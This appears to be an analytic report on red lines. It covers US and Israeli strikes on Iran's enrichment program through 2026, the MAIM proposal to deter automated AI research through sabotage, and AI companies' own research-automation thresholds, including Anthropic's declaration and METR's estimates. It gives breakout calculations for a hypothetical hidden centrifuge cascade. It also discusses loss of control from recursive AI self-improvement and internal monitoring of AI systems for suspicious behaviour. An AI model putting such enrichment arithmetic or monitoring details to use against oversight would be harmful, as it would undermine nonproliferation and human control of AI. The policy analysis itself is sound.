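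The strikes of June 2025 had brought Iran's uranium enrichment to a standstill, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), and as far as anyone outside Iran knew, it had not resumed. Trump, who had said that those strikes "obliterated" the program, told Congress in February that Iran had restarted it. Satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not tell what it was for without visiting the sites. Iran may have been repairing the plants, clearing rubble or recovering equipment.

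The second attack helps test explanations of the first. Iran was adding quickly to its 60 percent stock in June 2025 but had apparently stopped by February 2026, so continued production was not necessary for an attack. Iran had weak defenses and most of its highly enriched uranium both times. Before the second attack, Netanyahu also pressed Trump for a joint strike on Iran's leaders, and the United States then assembled its largest force in the region since 2003.

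American officials said the war was meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but they also spoke of changing its government, responding to the killing of thousands of protesters that winter, and Iran's oil. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, who, according to the 2025 American intelligence assessment, had been withholding the order to build a bomb. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and nobody outside the leadership can say with confidence whether Mojtaba is more or less inclined to give that order.

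Nuclear sites were only some of the targets. In March the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent and had been a minor issue in the dispute over Iran's enrichment.

Iran replied with missiles and drones, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Fuel prices rose around the world. The two sides announced a ceasefire on 7 April but failed to reach a settlement in Islamabad a few days later. Iran then blockaded the strait, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. On 17 June Trump and President Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

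Closing the strait gave Iran leverage that its uranium had not. Brewer concluded that Iran's nuclear latency failed to prevent the first attack, and it did not prevent the second either, but the closure imposed costs that American voters noticed. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. In the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Kelsey Davenport and Shagheyegh Chris Rostampour quote Vice President JD Vance as saying, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump, however, told reporters that he would do it again.

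### Zero enrichment, again

Days before they signed the June memorandum, the two governments disagreed publicly about what it would say. A senior White House official said that Iran had agreed to dismantle its nuclear program and destroy its enriched uranium, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran says deal with US closer than ever as Trump lashes out*. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reported the same day that Iran's state news agency had said the final agreement should include Iran's right to enrich and to keep its enriched material.

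Trump then took a position closer to Iran's. *Iran may continue low-level uranium enrichment, Trump says* (Poladova, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he suggested that he could accept a 15-year arrangement and said that Iran could enrich uranium, but only ever to levels with no military use. A year earlier his envoy had ruled out even 1 percent. Trump did not name a percentage, and there is no obvious one on physical grounds, since most of the enrichment work for a bomb is already done by the time uranium reaches the level of ordinary reactor fuel.

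The memorandum postponed the question. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), American officials who read the draft aloud to journalists said it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. In exchange, the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. Sixty days of talks were supposed to settle the rest.

Dilution would have lengthened breakout time considerably. Suppose Iran has one hidden cascade of 175 centrifuges, each as productive as those at Fordow in early 2025. Starting from 60 percent uranium and discarding tails at 20 percent, the cascade would take three weeks (about 62 SWU) to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. If Iran first diluted the uranium to 3.67 percent, the same cascade would take 22 months (about 1,900 SWU with tails at 0.3 percent).

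But dilution leaves the uranium-235 in the country. Diluting the 440.9 kg to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would produce almost nine metric tons, enough for about twelve bombs if Iran enriched it all again. Ten such cascades would cut the 22 months to a little over two. The safety gained from dilution therefore depends on how many centrifuges Iran is allowed to run, and inspectors would have to be able to count them. Sending the uranium abroad would solve more of the problem, but the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled that out, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

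After the ceasefire collapsed, the American demand became less clear. In October Vance called for something "meaningful" on enrichment capacity and asked why Iran needed uranium enriched to 60 percent. Al-Monitor noted that he might have been dropping the demand for zero enrichment or only describing a first step. "Meaningful" is imprecise in Altman's sense, because Iran could close a few cascades and claim to have complied.

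Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported that by early November Washington was seeking nuclear concessions at the start of any new deal, and Iran was reviewing proposals from mediators. Trump was threatening to return to full-scale war after the midterm elections. On 12 November he said instead that the United States did not need a deal, and he moved Vance to domestic issues. The Arms Control Association thinks he is unlikely to escalate, given opposition in both parties. However, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that the talks had stalled over the stockpile and that mediators were warning of renewed conflict.

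At the start of December 2026, Iran faced three different limits on enrichment. The Security Council's resolutions required zero enrichment, Trump had said in June that he would accept a low level, and Vance had asked for a meaningful reduction. Iran accepted none of them as a condition for avoiding attack.

### What inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025 the IAEA had detailed knowledge of Iran's declared uranium. It had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent and inferred the other 8 kg from operating records. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. None had returned to the bombed sites by November 2026.

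The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material is. Inspectors now have to find and measure everything again. If they find less than expected, some of the missing uranium may be buried under collapsed tunnels, some may have leaked away, and Iran may have moved some. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

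Inspectors have also never seen the Isfahan plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex where Iran stored much of its 60 percent uranium. If they are right, Iran may have feed material and an enrichment hall in the same mountain. Satellite images show vehicles coming and going at the entrance, but they could be there for many kinds of work.

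The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the 2025 strikes disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the plants inspectors had been watching and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium there, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The hypothetical cascade of 175 machines is less than 1 percent of that number. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot say whether Iran has 175 centrifuges in storage.

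Iran bears much of the responsibility for the loss of knowledge. It had been reducing inspectors' access for four years before the first attack, and in July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation. In September it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board demanded a full account of its uranium. It let inspectors into most of its undamaged facilities that winter, but in the autumn of 2026 they visited only Bushehr.

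Iran says the threat of another attack prevents monitoring. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quotes Iran objecting to "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by Trump against its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. It has some reason to worry that an inspector's report of where its uranium is could help someone choose targets. The same secrecy would serve a government building a bomb, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

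The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject the excuse. At the board's meeting on 19 November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's safeguards agreement gives it no right to suspend inspections because of a threat. Grossi had said in June that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, 2026, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*), but five months later he was still asking for access.

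The loss of inspection makes every enrichment limit harder to enforce. In January 2023 inspectors found particles at 83.7 percent within days of an undeclared change at Fordow. If Iran enriched uranium to 90 percent in a tunnel today, no inspector would be there to take a swab. Other governments would depend on spies, intercepted messages and satellite images. This may be enough, since Israel has penetrated Iran deeply, but an intelligence agency cannot easily publish its evidence, and other governments have less reason to believe its claims than a measurement by the IAEA.

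### Late enforcement or force without a limit

Defenders of the attacks can say that Israel and the United States finally enforced a limit they had declared for years. American presidents had always said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu had said since 2012 that Israel would draw its line earlier, at the capability to make one, and Trump said in February 2025 that he would not tolerate such a capability either. By then Iran had enough uranium for about ten bombs and was doing research that would help it build one. Trump had also given Iran a precise warning with a 60-day deadline, and the attack came almost as soon as it passed.

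On this view, enforcement was delayed because it was too dangerous while Hezbollah's rockets and Iran's air defenses were intact. The risk became acceptable in 2025. A government that waits for a better moment to enforce its limit has not abandoned it, though its rival may think so.

Critics can answer that Iran obeyed the most specific limit Israel had set. Israeli officials had indicated in 2023 that enrichment to 90 percent was their red line, and Iran stayed at 60 percent. American intelligence had found no order to build a bomb, and both attacks came during negotiations. "Capability" has no agreed meaning, so a government that uses it as a limit can decide afterwards that its rival had passed it. A deadline for talks differs from a limit on a program because the side that sets the deadline can also set terms that the other will refuse.

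The first reading fits 2025 fairly well. Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its weapons research had both advanced since 2023, and accepting Trump's terms would probably have spared it an attack that June, though it would have meant giving up a program it had defended for two decades. The reading fits 2026 poorly, because enrichment had apparently stopped and the aims of the war included changing the government, so it is hard to see what enrichment level would have kept Iran safe.

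The difference matters for other states because deterrence requires a believable promise of safety below the line as well as a believable threat. A government that watched Iran stop short of 90 percent and get bombed has less reason to trust the next such promise. If it has no enrichment plant, it may decide that building one is too dangerous, which would suit those who favored the attacks. If it already has one, it may decide to hide its program or finish a bomb quickly. Iran is the first state to face this latter choice, and the IAEA cannot tell what it has chosen.

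## The 2025 proposal to deter automated AI research

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff based on threats of sabotage, three months before Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

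### Who deters whom

In the usual version, the United States and China deter each other. Each fears that the other will build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system might use it to invent weapons that defeat other countries' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that in either case a rival has reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds, because afterward the rival may be too weak to resist.

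The response threatened in "Superintelligence Strategy" starts with spying and covert interference. It can escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, in the worst case, a wider war, though the paper says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. It also argues that a state probably could not protect itself, since an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states leave data centers unfortified, build them far from cities, and accept inspections that help rivals tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. It says it is not advocating attacks but describing a situation that states are already approaching.

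Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, it threatens to interrupt a project still under way, which is closer to what Israel and the United States did to Iran. The paper's historical examples show this. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. Of the three, only the Stuxnet attack was carried out. China went on to test its first bomb in 1964, and Iran still had more centrifuges in 2012 than in 2009.

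### What would trigger sabotage

The paper is vague about what a state must do to provoke sabotage. It refers to "destabilizing AI projects" without defining the term, and it expects a state to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". An appendix names three capabilities that should guide policy: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It does not specify how much of any of them would justify an attack. The paper lists defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clean technical solution.

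The best candidate for a red line in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people, as they do today. Its example is one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper describes loss of control as the likely result of a recursion at full speed.

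Hendrycks later made the suggestion more explicit in a post on X, quoted by MIRI, that gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He called it the most credible path to superintelligence, and said it would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain why a recursion would matter more than an ordinary lead. Wildeford and Delaney had observed in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an article in Wildeford's newsletter, that China was only about six months behind the United States, a gap that seems too small for world domination. But if research then sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that people would oversee very little of the work in a recursion, so even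 a state's allies would have reason to fear one. By contrast, they consider "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) too empty a term to base a threat on.

Another advantage of the line is that full automation is an endpoint, not a chosen number like Reagan's 5 percent. The line is still incomplete in Altman's sense, because a state could get much of the benefit without reaching full automation. Suppose AI works at 100 times human speed, as in the paper's illustration, and people do the remaining tasks one after another at their usual pace.

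| Share of the research work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 91 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 50 times |
| 100 percent | 100 times |

Automating the last percentage point of the work doubles the speed of research, which is a reason to treat full automation as special. But a state could reach the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while people still did 9 percent of the work, and it could truthfully deny that its research was fully automated. Actual speed-ups would be lower because experiments also need computing time, but a shortage of computing power would not make the final step to full automation any easier to detect.

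The paper's conclusion also expresses the hope that states will one day run a slow recursion together, under joint supervision and with shared benefits. The proposal is therefore meant to deter fast, unilateral recursion, so a rival would have to judge the recursion's pace and supervision as well as whether it was happening.

### Too late or too vague

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, checked MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three are his conditions for a usable red line. The other four are that the deterring state could carry out its threat, that it would, that the damage would outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and that the rival weighs losses against gains at all. He thinks the red line is the proposal's main weakness.

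He considers automated research about as late as anyone could draw a line, since the dangerous process has already started by the time a state crosses it. Some people think that process could be too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. That would leave time for sabotage, but perhaps not much. If a government took three months to notice a recursion, confirm it and agree on a response, a project running at ten times the normal pace would already have made two and a half years' worth of progress.

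An earlier red line could forbid models capable of automating research, but it would also restrict much ordinary work. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, even if the developer does not intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also add to a model's abilities after training.

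Abecassis therefore prefers limits on advanced chip factories or on concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Such limits resemble the ban on enrichment plants that the United States pursued in the 1970s. They would prevent anyone from developing advanced AI at all, which would lose or delay some of its benefits. MIRI wants such a halt anyway, but a reader who does not may find the sacrifice too great. Hendrycks and Khoja concede part of Abecassis's argument, saying that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspections could help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins.

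Abecassis argues that this reliance on inspections is circular. According to the original paper, the threat of sabotage should make rivals open their projects to inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI developers and that a dangerous standoff would give both sides a reason to accept verification. A standoff might have that effect, though Iran accepted its most intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, not under threat alone.

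For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees disagreed about whether red lines would help. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. Outsiders can check a benchmark score, but it may be a poor measure of the risk of runaway progress. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes that risk better, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

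Another participant said lines set too early could hamper useful work and lines set too late would be useless. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The interviewers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the study is better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. The interviewers also asked about red lines in general, including ones companies would enforce on themselves, rather than specifically about sabotage by foreign governments.

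### Whether a rival would notice

Even a well-chosen line is of little use if governments cannot tell when a rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that MAIM focuses too much on chips, data centers and computing power, which spies can count, and too little on new algorithms and better ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, and American intelligence would have to follow it across many laboratories and sites.

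Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. An example with invented figures shows how hard it is to avoid the first mistake. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion, and that intelligence agencies raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if it has and 10 percent if it has not. An alarm would then be correct only about 30 percent of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2 percent would raise this to 68 percent, which is still a weak basis for attacking a nuclear power.

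Spying brings its own dangers, because an agent who can see a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods. Each side therefore has reason to hide its work and perhaps to spread false information about it. A government that expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to success may attack first. Arnold nevertheless thinks MAIM could work if states tracked more indicators and set clear thresholds for action.

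An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point uses the term "threshold observability" for the difficulty of telling when a threshold has been crossed. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that showed the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some senior officials in Washington did not believe it until they saw further evidence. According to the essay, a self-improving AI system would probably leave no such physical trace when it starts running, and people may accept only gradually that superintelligence exists.

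The filters detected an explosion, though, not the years of work that led to it, so American officials could not have used them to stop the Soviet program earlier. The 1949 case shows how much easier it is to detect a test than a gradual advance, in nuclear weapons or in AI.

Some evidence about AI may also become harder to get. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do withhold these models, a foreign government could no longer learn about a rival's best model by buying a subscription.

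Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true and fairly answers critics who blame MAIM for the danger, but it does not show that threatening sabotage would work under those conditions.

### Whether a rival would act

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would carry out the threat. Companies train AI models every day, and almost everyone considers this legitimate, while missile strikes on data centers are far outside accepted behavior. A government would have to be very confident that superintelligence was near and would be decisive before taking such a risk. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right that norms can change, but a change that came too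 late would not deter the first recursion.

The other side could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as proof that a vague threat can deter. But if such a threat deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter China from attacking American data centers. A saboteur could try to stay below the unstated threshold, but would then do less damage.

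Small attacks might only delay a project. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has joined, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but carried on.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. A state that obeys the threat and stops its project loses about as much as one that ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that rivals should attach the threat only to especially risky methods such as recursion, leaving a state free to develop AI in safer ways. They add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a good answer only if the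 boundary between safer and riskier methods is clear, because otherwise a state cannot be confident that holding back will prevent an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can settle that boundary as they go, by starting with an ambiguous line, clarifying it in talks, and using early, limited sabotage to show that a rival has gone too far. But they also say MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack. An anonymous attack may slow a project, but a victim that mistakes it for an ordinary fault does not learn from it where the line is.

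Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later reviewed both sides and offered a better example of useful ambiguity than the cyber threat. No one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do near NATO territory to get shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it risked no response. These flights vary by degree, as AI projects do, but they don't build on one another the way a laboratory's research does.

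Delaney describes automated research as "fuzzy and continuous" and expects that a state could advance by salami tactics. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that events would unfold as MAIM predicts. These figures are personal judgments, and raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39 percent.

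In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might take that risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were evident. They agree with Hendrycks about which development could provoke a response, but their argument depends on rivals being able to see that development, which Arnold and the Modern War Institute essay doubt.

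Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier preferred deterrence to racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), though they expected deterrence to slow AI progress, not halt it permanently. They also warned that if states learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### Nuclear attack or nuclear proliferation

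Much of this debate compares AI development with a nuclear attack, which is a discrete event. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, beginning with a clear red line and a visible attack, and find that MAIM lacks most of them or may lack them. A formal example comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which contrasts an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike starts to pay when the prize reaches

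V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth about 910 to justify a strike when π is 10 percent, but only about 12 when π is 90 percent. The paper argues that an AI race lacks the protection that the threat of retaliation provides, because the loser would have no credible second strike. The formula concerns a single decision to attack, so it has no term for how far a rival's program has advanced.

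The spread of nuclear weapons is a closer match, because a nuclear program also advances gradually and rivals could intervene at many points. Several writers on MAIM make this comparison, some only in passing.

| Source | Comparison with the building of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Stuxnet and American plans against China's program; AI chips treated like enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists |
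| Hendrycks and Khoja | American preemption of Iran's nuclear program |
| Wildeford and Delaney | A footnote on states outside the five recognized nuclear powers |
| MIRI | A short "breakout" distance; the limited effect of Stuxnet |
| Modern War Institute | Detection of the first Soviet test |

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the comparison most. They say critics are wrong to ask whether MAIM has MAD's secure second strike or clear attribution, because MAIM works by preemption. If they are right, the history of Pakistan and Iran is more relevant to their proposal than the Cold War standoff, and less reassuring about red lines.

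Wildeford and Delaney are right that AI lacks a clear red line, but they overstate how clear the nuclear one was. They write in a footnote that for most countries the red line is the building of nuclear weapons, and that "luckily this line is also quite clear and visible". Yet American officials could not establish in the 1980s whether Pakistan had a finished bomb, and in 2025 they disagreed about how to describe Iran, which had enough uranium for several.

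The comparison with nuclear attack still matters for enforcement, because neither Pakistan in 1984 nor Iran in 2025 could answer an attack with a nuclear strike on the United States, while China and the United States can each retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons.

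## AI developers' own thresholds for automated research, 2025 to 2026

The red line between states is still a proposal, but AI companies have already set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company plans to take when its models acquire them. Both lists include automating AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

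### What the policies say

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research without human help. An early sign of this would be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", and a later one would be new generations of models taking a fifth as long to develop as in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at High. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

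The late test would confirm the danger only after much of the progress had happened, since three months at the faster pace produce as much progress as 15 months at the old one.

In March 2025 Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which Anthropic defined as two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to early 2024, in a single year. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from any misaligned goals to an acceptable level. At the higher one, it also needed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model.

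Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the version that took effect in July 2026 gives two ways to meet the research threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

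Since Anthropic's revisions, replacing entry-level researchers no longer crosses the threshold unless it also doubles the pace of progress. The baseline is also less definite. The 2025 policy used a fixed period, while the 2026 policy compares current progress both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For example, if models used to improve by 10 points a year on average and 12 in their best stretch, an improvement of 20 points a year would be double the average but only about 1.7 times the best stretch.

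Anthropic's plans for the threshold mostly involve closer monitoring. It intends to record critical AI development work, which it calls "eyes on everything", and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports subject to outside review. Zinner's list of these plans does not include a pause. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

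If AI made a company's models improve three times as fast as before, the company would therefore have crossed Anthropic's line but not met the late test for OpenAI's Critical threshold. A government borrowing a definition from the industry would have to choose between the two.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's evidence was disputed before its models came near the threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes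 that Anthropic's report depended substantially on nonpublic evidence.

Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version of its next report, in August, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

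METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

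Anthropic's public position then changed several times in two weeks, mainly in documents for its planned sale of shares.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had missed one in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
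| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

The last statement comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As Zinner quotes it, Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on the performance of its existing models. This statement does not contradict the previous day's, which concerned a single model.

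Anthropic had a good reason to count expectations, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work behind it, and a company that waits for the result will take its precautions late. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

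Where Anthropic made the announcement also makes it harder to interpret. The company was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 to $64 billion in total. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to advertise rapid progress, so readers cannot tell from Anthropic's motives whether it declared the threshold met too early or too late.

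The declaration had little immediate effect that outsiders could see. Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

Five days before that filing, METR published the closest outside look at research automation so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

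How close this puts Anthropic to its threshold depends on the measure used. The benchmark figures below use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The last two come from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
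| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Researchers' labor, Cotra's estimate | About 10 times |
| Researchers' labor, informal reports from Anthropic staff | About 12 times |

The figures of about 2 and about 10 can both be right because they measure different things. Cotra notes that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If better methods used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

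Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Discovering methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The result is sensitive to her assumptions. If labor mattered twice as much as computing power for experiments, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. Her general point, that AI must speed up researchers by considerably more than a factor of two to double the overall pace, holds either way. Anthropic could therefore have already reached a red line at "ten times faster", or still be well short of it, depending on whether the line refers to the speed of the researchers or of progress in the models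 they build.

The cause of the faster pace is harder to establish than the pace itself. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, enough to raise the pace to 1.7 times by itself. That would satisfy a policy that requires AI to contribute only a substantial part of a doubling, but not one that requires AI alone to double the pace.

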